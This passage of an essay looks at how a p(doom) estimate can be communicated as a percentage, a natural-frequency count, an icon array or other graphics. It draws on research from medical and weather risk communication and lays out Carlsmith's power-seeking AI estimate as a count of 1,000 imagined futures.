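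Forecasters can take advantage of this. Harford tells of Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster who borrowed his methods from Isaac Newton. The methods worked poorly, but Babson advertised the forecasts that had come true. Listeners may also care how a forecaster arrived at the number. In *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, Valentine (2026) compares p(doom) to a financial adviser's estimate of a 0.05 percent chance of ruin, which the adviser later admits was a guess.

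### Ten quiet years

If everyone is alive in September 2036, that would neither refute nor confirm Hubinger's forecast. His figure is a minimum, so survival would be strong evidence against the highest probabilities it allows but very weak evidence against the lowest.

If no catastrophe happened, the reason would matter more than the fact that none did. Harford repeats a story about a mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. The forecast may have been perfectly accurate, but it was little use to them because they had not considered whether the power would be in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. A p(doom) can leave out something similar. Suppose Ruth and Omar both say 10 percent, and both think only superintelligence could cause the catastrophe. Ruth gives superintelligence a 50 percent chance of arriving by the deadline and, if it does,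 a 20 percent chance of killing everyone by then. Omar puts those chances at 12.5 percent and 80 percent.

| By September 2036 | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has built superintelligence | 50% | 87.5% |
| Somebody has built it, and humanity survives | 40% | 2.5% |
| It has killed everyone | 10% | 10% |

Survival alone does not favour either forecast, since Ruth and Omar each gave it a 90 percent chance. If superintelligence has arrived and people are still alive, the evidence favours Ruth by 16 to 1 (40/2.5). If nobody has built it, the evidence favours Omar by 1.75 to 1, but his fear that superintelligence would be deadly remains untested. If a newspaper had printed only their p(doom) in 2026, its editors could not tell from those figures whether to ask Ruth or Omar about the next ten years.

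## Restating the chance as a count of cases

If people misread a percentage because they haven't been told which cases it refers to, a forecaster could name the cases and count them. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues wanted weather forecasters to do this, so that "a 30 percent chance of rain tomorrow" would become rain on 3 out of 10 days like tomorrow. Gigerenzer had already shown that counts help people reason about medical tests. But those problems require people to combine several probabilities, while "a 10 percent chance of doom" contains only one.

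### Eight of 103

Suppose 1 percent of the people who take a screening test have a disease. The test is positive for 80 percent of the people who have it and for 9.6 percent of those who don't. How likely is someone who tests positive to have the disease?

The answer is 7.8 percent. It comes from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, which here divides the chance of being ill and testing positive by the chance of testing positive at all:

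(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078

Few people get this right. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) cites a study in which 95 out of 100 physicians, given a version of the problem about breast cancer, estimated the chance at between 70 and 80 percent.

Among 1,000 people taking the test, 10 are ill, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 who are healthy, 95 also test positive. That makes 103 positive results, and 8 of them, again 7.8 percent, come from people who are ill. The calculation now takes only one addition and one division, and it uses whole numbers.

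A natural frequency is a count of cases within a larger count, like the 8 ill people among the 103 who test positive. The counts must all come from one group that is repeatedly divided. A doctor could also say that 800 of every 1,000 ill people test positive, and 96 of every 1,000 healthy people. These aren't natural frequencies, because each starts from a separate group of 1,000, so her patient has to remember that the disease is rare and account for that. Natural frequencies already include the rarity, because only ten of the original 1,000 people were ill.

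Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 problems of this kind to 60 students in Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem. An answer counted as correct only if the student reached the right number and showed working that led to it. Students got 16 percent of answers right when the problems used percentages and 46 percent when they used natural frequencies. In a shorter version that gave only the two figures needed for the solution, the shares were 28 and 50 percent, so part of the difficulty with percentages is the number of steps.

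A second study, with 15 students in Konstanz, is less famous but more relevant to p(doom). The researchers kept the percentages but described half of them as relative frequencies, such as "1 percent of women" instead of "the probability that a woman". The students gave 60 correct answers out of 540 with the relative frequencies and 66 out of 540 with the probabilities. Referring to a group of people did not help when the students still had to multiply percentages.

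Later research has confirmed that natural frequencies help, but by less than earlier results suggested. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) reported that physicians answered correctly 46 percent of the time when given counts. In *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective*, a meta-analysis of twenty years of experiments, McDowell and Jacobs (2016) found an average success rate of 24 percent with natural frequencies and 4 percent with probabilities. That is a sixfold improvement, but three-quarters of the people given natural frequencies still got the answer wrong.

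### Why the counts help

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage propose that people handle counts well because minds evolved to learn from cases encountered one after another. Bumblebees, ducks, rats and ants all behave as if they kept track of how often things happen, and the researchers assume that early humans did too. Percentages, by contrast, became common only in the nineteenth century.

The rival explanation, nested sets, is that natural frequencies help because they make it easy to see that the 8 ill people are among the 103 who tested positive. Any other format that made this as easy to see should help as much. Three experiments by Evans, Handley and colleagues, in *Frequency versus probability formats in statistical word problems*, support this explanation. Frequency formats were not generally better than probability formats. According to Ripberger and colleagues' summary, neither format helped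 much unless the wording led people to picture one set inside another.

The two accounts also differ over who should benefit. If the skill is automatic, it shouldn't depend much on how a person thinks, whereas working out which set lies inside which takes some analysis. Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer, in *Ecological rationality or nested sets*, found that individual differences in thinking predicted success. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, tested 342 college students and found that natural frequencies mainly helped those who were already good with numbers. Both results fit the nested-sets account better. The second also suggests that counts may not help much with the readers who struggle most with percentages.

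Neither account gives much reason to expect that restating a bare p(doom) as a count would help. Counts may help because they resemble experience, but nobody has experienced any of the cases being counted. Or they may help because they show one set inside another, but a single figure such as 10 percent leaves people nothing to calculate from the sets.

### One number on its own

Writing "1 in 10" instead of "10 percent" is therefore a much smaller change than turning a screening problem into natural frequencies. The listener still has to ask "one in ten what?"

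Medical advice on this point is more careful than the slogan "use frequencies". *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for writers of patient leaflets and decision aids, advises against the sentence "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because it doesn't specify a denominator. It recommends saying that every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes, or that every year 10 percent of them do. Both versions are clearer because they name a group and a period of time, so the writer can use either a count or a percentage.

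Ripberger and colleagues' review of the research also found no consistent advantage for frequencies over percentages. In one study they cite, frequencies reduced errors, but the advantage largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for whether the wording named a reference class. In 2009, Susan Joslyn and Rebecca Nichols found that people understood a weather forecast better as a probability than as a frequency.

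Naming the reference class doesn't reliably prevent misunderstanding either. Juanchich and Sirota (2016), in *How to improve people's interpretation of probabilities of precipitation*, ran two studies with 1,337 people in Britain and the United States. Mentioning the reference class helped only when the forecast also made clear which area it covered. The researchers had suspected that the percent sign was misleading, since people also use percentages for shares of time and land, but replacing the number with words did not help.

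If their result about area carries over from rain forecasts to p(doom), it suggests defining the event before addressing the reference class. Someone who restates "a 10 percent chance of doom" as "10 cases in 100" addresses the class first, and the listener still doesn't know whether doom includes disempowerment or when it is expected.

Restating the chance as a count had its most striking success with Australian rainfall forecasts. Since the late 1980s, Australian forecasters have issued statements such as "In the next three months, the probability of getting above median rainfall is 30%". Rainfall is above the median in half of all seasons, so this statement means the season will probably be drier than normal. Coventry and Dalgleish (2015), in *Differences between the single‐event and frequency formats of seasonal‐climate‐forecast probability*, asked 63 people whether the statement meant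 wetter or drier conditions than normal, and 76 percent said wetter. When another 51 people read "3 in 10" instead, only 22 percent said wetter.

Adding one word to the original percentage worked about as well as the count. In the study in between, 71 people saw "only 30%", and their error rate was 24 percent. With groups this small, the difference between that and the count's 22 percent is not meaningful. Coventry and Dalgleish still prefer the count because they think it better conveys that a forecast is a matter of chance. But people seem to have gone wrong mainly because "above median rainfall" made them think of rain, and either change was enough to make them notice that 30 percent is low.

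Readers could make the same mistake with p(doom), since "a 10 percent chance of doom" also draws their attention to the unlikely outcome. Writing "only 10 percent" would correct the mistake but also imply that the risk is small, and hardly anybody who worries about extinction thinks 10 percent is small. "1 in 10" might correct it without implying that, but nobody appears to have tested this.

### The same risk feels different as a count

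Changing the format can also change how worried people are. For *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) sent questionnaires to all 1,487 members of a professional association for forensic psychiatry and got 409 back. In one part of the research, clinicians read about a patient whom a mental health facility was considering for discharge. Of those told that patients like him had a 20 percent chance of committing an act of violence, 21 percent refused to discharge him. Of those told that 20 out of every 100 patients like him would commit an act of violence, 41 percent refused.

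The change of wording nearly doubled the refusals, even though these were specialists reading about an ordinary decision in their own field. The reference class can't explain the difference, because both versions referred to similar patients. Slovic and colleagues think the count brought more frightening images to mind, since twenty people out of a hundred doing something violent are easier to picture than a 20 percent chance. *Communicating Violence Risk*, which reports a later survey of 226 clinical psychologists, points out that if they are right, other ways of making the violence easy to picture, such as a vivid description, should also make clinicians more cautious.

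Extinction is already a vivid outcome, so a count may add less to readers' worry than it did in the discharge decision, or it may add a great deal. The experiment doesn't show which. Still, a writer who changes "10 percent" to "10 out of 100" for clarity can't assume that readers' level of worry will stay the same.

The choice of denominator can also affect how large a chance seems. Ripberger and colleagues describe a study in which pregnant women saw risks written either as "1 in X" or with a larger numerator, such as "10 in 100". The women thought the risk was higher in the "1 in X" form, although they understood both forms equally well. In a study of lotteries, people also judged their chances to be higher when they were written as "1 in X".

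Denominator neglect, another well-known effect, works in the opposite direction. *Frequency or total number*, a study of how people perceived the risk from COVID-19, describes it as the tendency to attend to the top number of a ratio and ignore the bottom one. People who do this should see 10 in 100 as more than 1 in 10, because 10 is more than 1. Ripberger and colleagues say this bias is common but does not appear in every situation. For a p(doom) of 10 percent, then, one line of research predicts more alarm from "1 in 10" and the other from "10 in 100".

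The format also affects the estimates people give. Clinicians in Slovic and colleagues' study gave lower estimates on a frequency scale than on a probability scale. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports the same effect for avalanches in Scotland. Among forecast users asked what "likely" meant, 54 percent of those who answered in frequencies gave a figure of 50 percent or less, compared with 18 percent of those who answered in percentages. The frequency answers also varied more. The study leaves open whether this happens outside rare and severe events, a category that includes human extinction.

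If these findings carry over to surveys about AI, experts will give lower estimates when asked "in how many cases out of 100?" than when asked for a percentage, but readers will find the same estimate more frightening as a count than as a percentage.

One experiment did concern extinction from AI. As part of the tournament of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2 percent. In a follow-up, it asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X" after they had seen ten examples of other odds. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower:

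0.02 × 30,000,000 = 600,000

The follow-up changed both the form of the answer and the list of examples, so the results don't show how much each contributed. People may have compared extinction from AI with the listed examples and decided it was somewhat less likely than a given baby becoming US president. Either way, most of these respondents can't have had a settled probability before they were asked. The size of the change in answers surprised the institute's staff, who expected a smaller change among experts because most of them had already thought about the subject.

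### Ten of a hundred what?

A writer who still wants to express a p(doom) of 10 percent as a count has to specify what the 100 in "10 out of 100" refers to. There are four obvious choices, and each adds a claim that was not part of the original estimate.

"In 10 out of 100 worlds like ours, AI kills everyone" has the same form as "On 3 out of 10 days like tomorrow, it rains." Meteorologists have records of days like tomorrow, but there are no records of other worlds, so the 10 out of 100 is a hypothetical frequency, meaning how often something would happen in cases that don't exist.

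Alan Hájek attacked the use of such frequencies to define probability in a paper called *Fifteen Arguments Against Hypothetical Frequentism*. Several of his objections apply here. People turned to frequencies because they can observe them, and nobody can observe these. There may also be no fact about what would happen in the imaginary cases, any more than there is a fact about how a coin would have landed if someone had tossed it yesterday. And even if every world had exactly a 10 percent chance of doom, the count needn't come out at 10. With 100 independent worlds, the probability of exactly ten dooms is

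100! / (10! × 90!) × 0.1¹⁰ × 0.9⁹⁰ ≈ 0.13

With infinitely many worlds, the share of doomed worlds would almost certainly converge to 10 percent, but only if someone put the worlds in order. Worlds don't come in a sequence as coin tosses do, so if infinitely many are doomed and infinitely many are safe, one could list them alternately and get a share of 50 percent.

*Hypothetical frequencies as approximations* defends hypothetical frequencies against Hájek's objections by treating them as inexact descriptions of something real. This defence is reasonable for coins, because a long run of actual tosses resembles an endless one, but it helps little with an event that has never happened and can happen only once.

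The phrase "like ours" is also ambiguous. If the worlds match ours in every respect, including how hard it is to align AI, then a researcher who thinks that this difficulty alone decides the outcome must believe that all 100 worlds end the same way. She can be 10 percent sure of doom and still think the count is either 0 or 100. If the worlds match ours only in what she knows, the count just restates her uncertainty. The sentence is then harmless, but a reader would not guess that this is all it means.

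"Of every 100 things to which I give a 10 percent chance, 10 happen" is a claim about calibration. It refers to real cases, and anyone with the forecaster's records can check it. It may well be roughly true of a superforecaster with a long history, though even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would usually see between 4 and 16 of 100 such events happen.

Evan Hubinger has no published record of this kind, so the claim would only be a hope for his estimate. It would also turn a statement about AI into one about the forecaster. Its one advantage is that forecasters would have to notice if they couldn't honestly write the sentence.

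Weather services run many simulations of tomorrow and count the wet ones, so "rain in 30 of 100 simulations" can be literally true. "Extinction in 10 of 100 model runs" would be false for almost any published p(doom), because nobody has a tested simulation of the arrival of superhuman AI. A programmer could easily write a simulation that draws a random number and ends in extinction a tenth of the time, but it would produce the right count only because she had built her own probability of extinction into it.

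This wording is also ambiguous when applied to AI. Readers may take "model" to mean a language model and conclude that a tenth of chatbots predict that they will kill us.

**Experts.** "10 out of 100 experts expect it" is a different claim from a 10 percent chance of doom. It is at least about real people, and a survey could establish it, but it would be false if all 100 experts put the chance at 10 percent, because none of them would then expect it. A journalist who chose this wording to help readers would be giving them a misreading of the probability.

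A fifth count comes closer to what a credence is. Hubinger could say that he thinks doom is at least as likely as drawing a marked ball from a bag in which 10 of the 100 balls are marked. Decision theorists have long used such comparisons to measure how strongly people believe things. The marked balls have a definite frequency, and the sentence compares only his confidence in the two outcomes, without claiming that catastrophes are like balls. It is true if he would rather bet on doom than on drawing a marked ball, ignoring the problem of collecting his winnings after doom. Its weakness is that it explains what the 10 percent means without giving any reason to believe it. No experiment seems to have tested it on readers of a p(doom), and some of them might conclude that he thinks extinction is a matter of luck.

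### From 1,000 futures to 51

Counts are much more useful when a p(doom) has parts. In 2021 Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which broke the danger into six steps and gave a credence for each on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened. The product was about 5 percent by 2070:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

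Few readers can see what matters in that line. We can instead imagine 1,000 futures, divided in the proportions that Carlsmith gave.

| Step | Credence, given the steps above | Futures left |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a reasonable cost, very capable AI that makes plans and understands its situation | 65% | 650 |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 520 |
| AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that will but is still attractive to use | 40% | 208 |
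| Some of the AI in use seeks power and does more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage | 65% | 135 |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 54 |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 51 |

Each row's figure is the figure above it multiplied by that row's credence, rounded to a whole number of futures. For instance, 40 percent of 520 is 208, and 65 percent of 208 is 135.2, which rounds to 135.

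These futures are as imaginary as the hundred worlds, but here they are only a way to lay out the arithmetic. The table is accurate if Carlsmith held these six credences and the multiplication is correct, and a reader can check both. The table would become misleading if a newspaper dropped the word "imagine" and reported that AI ends in catastrophe in 51 out of 1,000 futures.

The table shows what happens in the other 949 futures. In 350 of them, nobody can build the AI in time, and in 130 there is too little reason to. Another 312 avoid trouble because safe AI turns out not to be much harder to make. In 73, dangerous AI exists but never does damage on that scale, and in 81 it does but people stop it. In the last 3, humanity loses power for good but this is not a catastrophe. More than a third of the 949 futures are safe because the AI doesn't arrive by 2070, so someone who hears only "5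 percent" might think Carlsmith was more relaxed about alignment than he was.

The counts also prevent confusion between conditional and unconditional figures. Catastrophe happens in 51 of 1,000 futures, or about 5 percent, and in 51 of the 520 futures in which people can build the AI and want to, or about 10 percent. If the two percentages were printed in different articles, it would look as if the forecaster had changed their mind. With the counts, readers can see that both percentages refer to the same 51 futures, divided by different totals.

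This is the screening problem again, with a disaster in place of a positive test. Suppose AI does seek power one day and causes more than a trillion dollars of damage. That leaves 135 of the futures, and 51 of them end in catastrophe:

51 / 135 ≈ 0.38

By his own figures, Carlsmith's credence should then rise from 5 to 38 percent. A reader who had only the six percentages would have to work out which to drop and which to multiply. Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015), in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, found that natural frequencies also help with problems that have more parts than the screening example. Their problems were not about AI, and a chain of six steps is long, so the finding only suggests that natural frequencies might help here.

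A table like this can hide two weaknesses in the estimate. First, small errors build up along the chain. If each of Carlsmith's first five credences should have been a tenth higher (71.5 percent instead of 65, for example), the total would be 83 futures instead of 51. People who dislike giving high probabilities may lower each one slightly without noticing how much this lowers the total. Second, the chain counts only catastrophes that follow this path. Others, such as those caused by people deliberately using AI to build weapons, are among the 949 futures counted as safe.

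In 2022 Carlsmith raised his total estimate to above 10 percent, about double the original. Readers can't tell from the total alone which credences had changed. Doubling the third credence, from 40 to 80 percent, would leave 103 futures at the end, and so would doubling the fifth. Doubling the third would mean that safe AI is harder to build than he had thought, which would be a reason to put more money into alignment research. Doubling the fifth would mean that people are worse at stopping dangerous AI once it has begun to do damage, which would be a reason to prepare for that emergency.

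## Showing the chance as an icon array

An icon array shows a proportion as a grid of small symbols, some of them coloured. Doctors use arrays to explain risks to patients. For a disease that affects 10 percent of people, a typical array has 100 human figures in ten rows of ten, with one row coloured. It gives the same information as "10 in 100", but a patient can see the 90 who stay well as easily as the 10 who fall ill.

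### How arrays help patients

Arrays help most when people would otherwise ignore the denominator of a ratio. Garcia-Retamero, Okan and Cokely (2012), in *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health*, describe a study in which 1,047 people from national samples in the United States and Germany read about an invented heart drug. In one version, 80 of the 800 patients who did not take the drug died of a heart attack, compared with 5 of the 100 who took it. The drug halves the risk, from 10 percent to 5, but someone who compares only the 80 deaths with the 5 will think it prevents nearly all heart attack deaths. Of the people with low numeracy, or skill with basic numbers, 71 percent overestimated the benefit, compared with 25 percent of the more numerate.

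Half of the participants also saw two icon arrays, one for each group of patients. When the groups differed in size, the arrays reduced the share of wrong answers from 74 to 42 percent among people with low numeracy, and from 26 to 15 percent among the others.

Galesic, Garcia-Retamero and Gigerenzer (2009), in *Using Icon Arrays to Communicate Medical Risks*, found a similar benefit among 59 people in their sixties and seventies and 112 students in Berlin. In one task, some participants read that aspirin lowers the risk of a stroke or heart attack by 13 percent, and others read that it lowers the risk from 8 percent to 7 percent. Half of the participants also saw arrays of 1,000 circles, with 80 black circles for people who did not take aspirin and 70 for people who did. The arrays made answers more accurate, especially among people who were worse with numbers than others their age. Part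 of this improvement is unsurprising, because the arrays showed how common strokes and heart attacks are, which "by 13 percent" leaves out. But the arrays also seem to have helped people whose text already gave both percentages.

The case for arrays is weaker for p(doom), because it is a single percentage with no second group to compare it with. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 99 articles on how people read and remember single probabilities in health. Five findings concerned adding a full array to a number. The array helped people answer questions better in two, made no difference in two, and reduced how much they remembered in one.

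Arrays also don't suit everyone with low numeracy. Garcia-Retamero and colleagues stress that people also differ in graph literacy, the ability to read charts. *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph* cites a survey in which people on Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people with low incomes, understood risks better from bar graphs. But *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women* reports that its participants read an array of 100 people correctly more often than any other graphic. Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker (2025) drew on 316 papers in *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities* and found strong support for graphics that show the whole group, but they agree with earlier guidance that no single format is best for every purpose.

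A format can also change how large a risk seems. In a second experiment, Galesic and colleagues described invented cancers either in numbers or in arrays. On a scale from 1 to 15, people rated the seriousness of the risks at 10.3 when they saw numbers and 9.1 when they saw arrays, presumably because the arrays also showed everyone unaffected. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, judge the evidence for this effect strong. They also report that a risk seems larger when designers draw only the people affected, so four coloured figures on their own look like a bigger risk than "4 in 100". Adding a full array to "4 in 100" changed neither how likely the event seemed nor how worried people were. If these results carry over to p(doom), the safest choice is to print the number and the full array together.

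Better understanding may not lead to better decisions. In *Effects of icon arrays to communicate risk* (Price, Carlock and colleagues, 2022), students played a game in which they could try to defuse a bomb to gain 10 points, with a 5 to 25 percent chance of an explosion that would make them lose more than that. Students who saw arrays scored no better than those who saw percentages. When the researchers scattered the coloured icons around the grid instead of grouping them, students took fewer risks, apparently because scattered icons looked more numerous.

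### A tenth of humanity, or all of it

The usual icon array misrepresents the risk of extinction. Colouring ten of 100 human figures depicts a tenth of humanity dying, rather than a 10 percent chance that everyone dies. Some readers may already think "a 10 percent chance of doom" means that a tenth of people would die, and the array would reinforce their mistake.

Medical arrays work because one patient's illness usually has little to do with another's. Suppose that each of the world's 8.2 billion people separately faced a 10 percent risk of death. The expected number of deaths would be 820 million, and the standard deviation would be

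√(8.2 billion × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 27,000

The death toll would almost certainly be within about 80,000 of 820 million, so an icon array with a tenth of its figures coloured would be extremely accurate.

In an extinction, everyone shares one fate. The expected number of deaths is still 820 million, but the standard deviation is now

8.2 billion × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 2.46 billion

| | Separate 10 percent risks | 10 percent chance of extinction |
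|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 820 million | 820 million |
| Standard deviation | About 27,000 | 2.46 billion |
| Chance that nobody dies | Practically zero | 90% |
| Chance that about a tenth of people die | Practically certain | Zero |
| Chance that everybody dies | Practically zero | 10% |

The array does give a reader the right chance of her own death. If she imagines that one of the 100 figures is her, without knowing which, the chance that it is coloured is 10 percent, which is correct in both columns. She goes wrong when she considers whether other people would die too. The chance that all four members of a family die is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, if their risks are separate, but 1 in 10 if the risk is extinction.

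### Icons that stand for futures

Icons can also represent things other than people. Price and colleagues note that an array of 100 ovals, 15 of them red, could show a 15 percent chance that rain will spoil a picnic. Each oval represents a case in which the picnic takes place. A designer could also draw 100 globes, each standing for one way the next decade might go, and colour ten of them.

An array of 100 globes, each representing a possible future, solves the problem of shared fate, since everybody on a globe lives or dies together. But all the patients in a medical array could exist at once, whereas only one of the 100 futures will happen. The viewer must treat these futures as equally likely although nobody has listed them. The objection to counting imagined worlds applies to drawn ones too. The viewer also has to understand that the designer coloured ten globes because a researcher said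 "10 percent", not because anyone found disaster in ten cases.

Globes also lack one advantage of human figures. Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that people remember an array of human figures better than one of plain blocks. A designer could keep the figures by drawing ten separate crowds of 100 people and colouring everyone in one crowd. A tenth of the figures would be coloured, as in the medical array, but the picture would show that either everyone in a crowd dies or no one does. The viewer would still have to realise that only one of the ten crowds will exist.

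Evan Hubinger's figure is particularly hard to draw because he gave only a minimum, "more than 10 percent", and an array needs a definite number of coloured icons. An accurate version would colour ten globes and mark the other 90 as uncertain. Journalists face a milder form of this problem with polls. In *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (2026), journalists describe showing a range instead of an exact percentage, and one suggests writing the average first with the range in brackets. That would suit a survey of many experts' estimates better than one researcher's lower bound.

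### Displays for one uncertain outcome

Election forecasters have spent years charting the chances of events that will happen only once. One of their tools is the quantile dotplot, which places a small number of dots along a scale, each representing an equal share of the probability. With 20 dots, each represents 5 percent. According to *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020), people estimated probabilities more accurately from dotplots than from density plots, the smooth curves that statisticians often use.

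A dotplot of deaths from AI would make it clear that extinction would kill everyone together. With 20 dots, a 10 percent chance of extinction and no chance of a lesser disaster would appear as 18 dots at zero and two at 8.2 billion. If someone also thought smaller disasters were possible, their plot would have dots in between. A viewer who reads the scale won't mistake two dots out of 20 for a tenth of the population.

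Another approach is to show possible outcomes one at a time, in an animation called a hypothetical outcome plot. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* reports that these plots helped people compare two or three uncertain quantities more accurately than error bars or violin plots did. An animation of a 10 percent p(doom) could show an empty world in about one frame in ten and a living world in the rest. But if a computer drew the frames at random, a viewer who stopped after 20 of them would have a 12 percent chance of seeing no catastrophe (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020) used the same 20 outcomes for its animations as for its dotplots. With that method, exactly two frames in every 20 could show an empty world.

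*Swaying the Public*, by Yang, Cai and colleagues, combined the two ideas for the 2022 US midterm elections. Visitors to the team's website watched balls fall through a board of pegs, as in the game Plinko, and pile up into a dotplot. A label explained that each ball was one election outcome, which is much like asking viewers to accept that each globe is one future. But the team had a forecasting model and used it to compute 20,000 equally likely outcomes for each election. An animation of p(doom) would only replay the number that the researcher had already given.

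*In Dice We Trust* (Yang, Mortenson and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people keep trusting a forecast after it fails. In one of its experiments, described in Northwestern Engineering's *Building informative and trustworthy election forecasts* (2024), participants went through ten simulated presidential elections, and the forecast was right in eight. Participants saw the forecast as a dotplot, the Plinko version, a histogram or plain text. Text and dotplots were among the most reliable displays, and the researchers suggest combining them. The good result for text suggests that p(doom) may not need a picture.

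A spinner with a tenth of its area shaded seems well suited to showing the chance of extinction, because a single spin decides the outcome for everyone. But in a medical study that Ancker and colleagues rate highly, people remembered risks better from a count with a static icon array than from a spinner they could turn themselves, perhaps just because the spinner was unfamiliar. A spinner could also suggest that luck will decide the outcome, which not every researcher who says "10 percent" believes.

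Dials are more familiar, at least from cars and the needle The New York Times used on election night in 2016. In one health study in the same review, people remembered a risk about equally well from a speedometer-style graphic and an icon array, and better from either than from a percentage alone. *Through a Live Elections Dashboard, Darkly* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a live dashboard of vote counting in the 2024 US election, and its interviews revealed tensions in how useful people found live forecasts. This evidence is less direct, because it concerns whether people want such displays rather than whether they read a needle correctly. On a p(doom) dial running from 0 to 100, a needle at 10 would sit reassuringly close to the safe end.

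### Whether a picture looks like evidence

A chart could make readers more likely to mistake a personal belief for a measurement, since most charts in newspapers show data. The little evidence from health doesn't support this worry. Ancker and colleagues found only three usable comparisons of trust in numbers and graphics. Two showed no difference. In the third, people trusted an array with a count and a verbal label less than they trusted several other graphics, but the designs differed in too many ways to say why.

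Small details may matter more than the choice between a number and a picture. In one study, people with low numeracy thought an array was truer when its icons were scattered and when it had fewer of them. In another, people trusted a percentage most when it had no decimal places or one, and trusted it less as the number of decimal places grew.

Election studies have found different effects on trust. Yang and colleagues found that their 2022 displays increased trust in the forecasts and intensified people's emotions. All four displays were pictures, so the result can't show that people trust a picture more than the same forecast in words. ASU News' *Showing uncertainty should build trust* (2026) reports nearly the opposite effect for election maps. When maps showed uncertainty, people rated them as much less accurate, correct and error-free, but hardly less fair or honest. This effect could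 be useful for p(doom), because a display that made the figure look less like an exact finding would represent it more accurately.

These studies are about trust, and people can trust a number without thinking that anyone measured it. So the studies don't show whether a picture makes a credence look like data.

### A fair test

It is unclear whether anyone has tested an icon array or dial of p(doom) on the public. A fair test would randomly assign people to groups and give everyone the same sentence, for example "An AI researcher says: I think there is a 10 percent chance that AI will kill all humans by September 2036." One group would see only the sentence. Each of the other groups would also see one picture: 100 people with ten coloured, 100 globes with ten coloured, ten crowds with one coloured, a spinner or a dial. If the wording varied, a picture shown with a clearer definition of doom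 would have an unfair advantage.

The researchers would then ask how many people will die if the event happens, and how likely it is that nobody will. Someone who answers "a tenth of the world" to the first question has misread the forecast. If 10 percent of participants made that mistake with the sentence alone and 15 percent with the array of people, the test would need about 700 participants in each of those groups for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The researchers should also measure numeracy and graph literacy, since an array might help some readers and confuse others.

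Participants would say whether they thought the 10 percent came from a count of past cases, a computer model, a survey or the researcher's own judgement. They would answer the same question about a figure that does come from counting, such as the share of people with pre-diabetes who develop diabetes each year, again with or without an array. If the array made people more likely to say that the researcher had counted cases of doom, it would be giving a belief borrowed authority by making it look like data. The diabetes question would show whether people can recognise a real count.

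Yang and colleagues also found that people's stated trust in a display differs from how they act on it, so a questionnaire alone is not enough. People can't learn about AI extinction from repeated outcomes, but a game could use invented islands. Each island has a volcano with a 10 percent chance of erupting and killing all 100 inhabitants, and players decide how many places to buy on a rescue ship. A player who buys ten places for every island has understood the percentage but not that the inhabitants would all die or all survive together.
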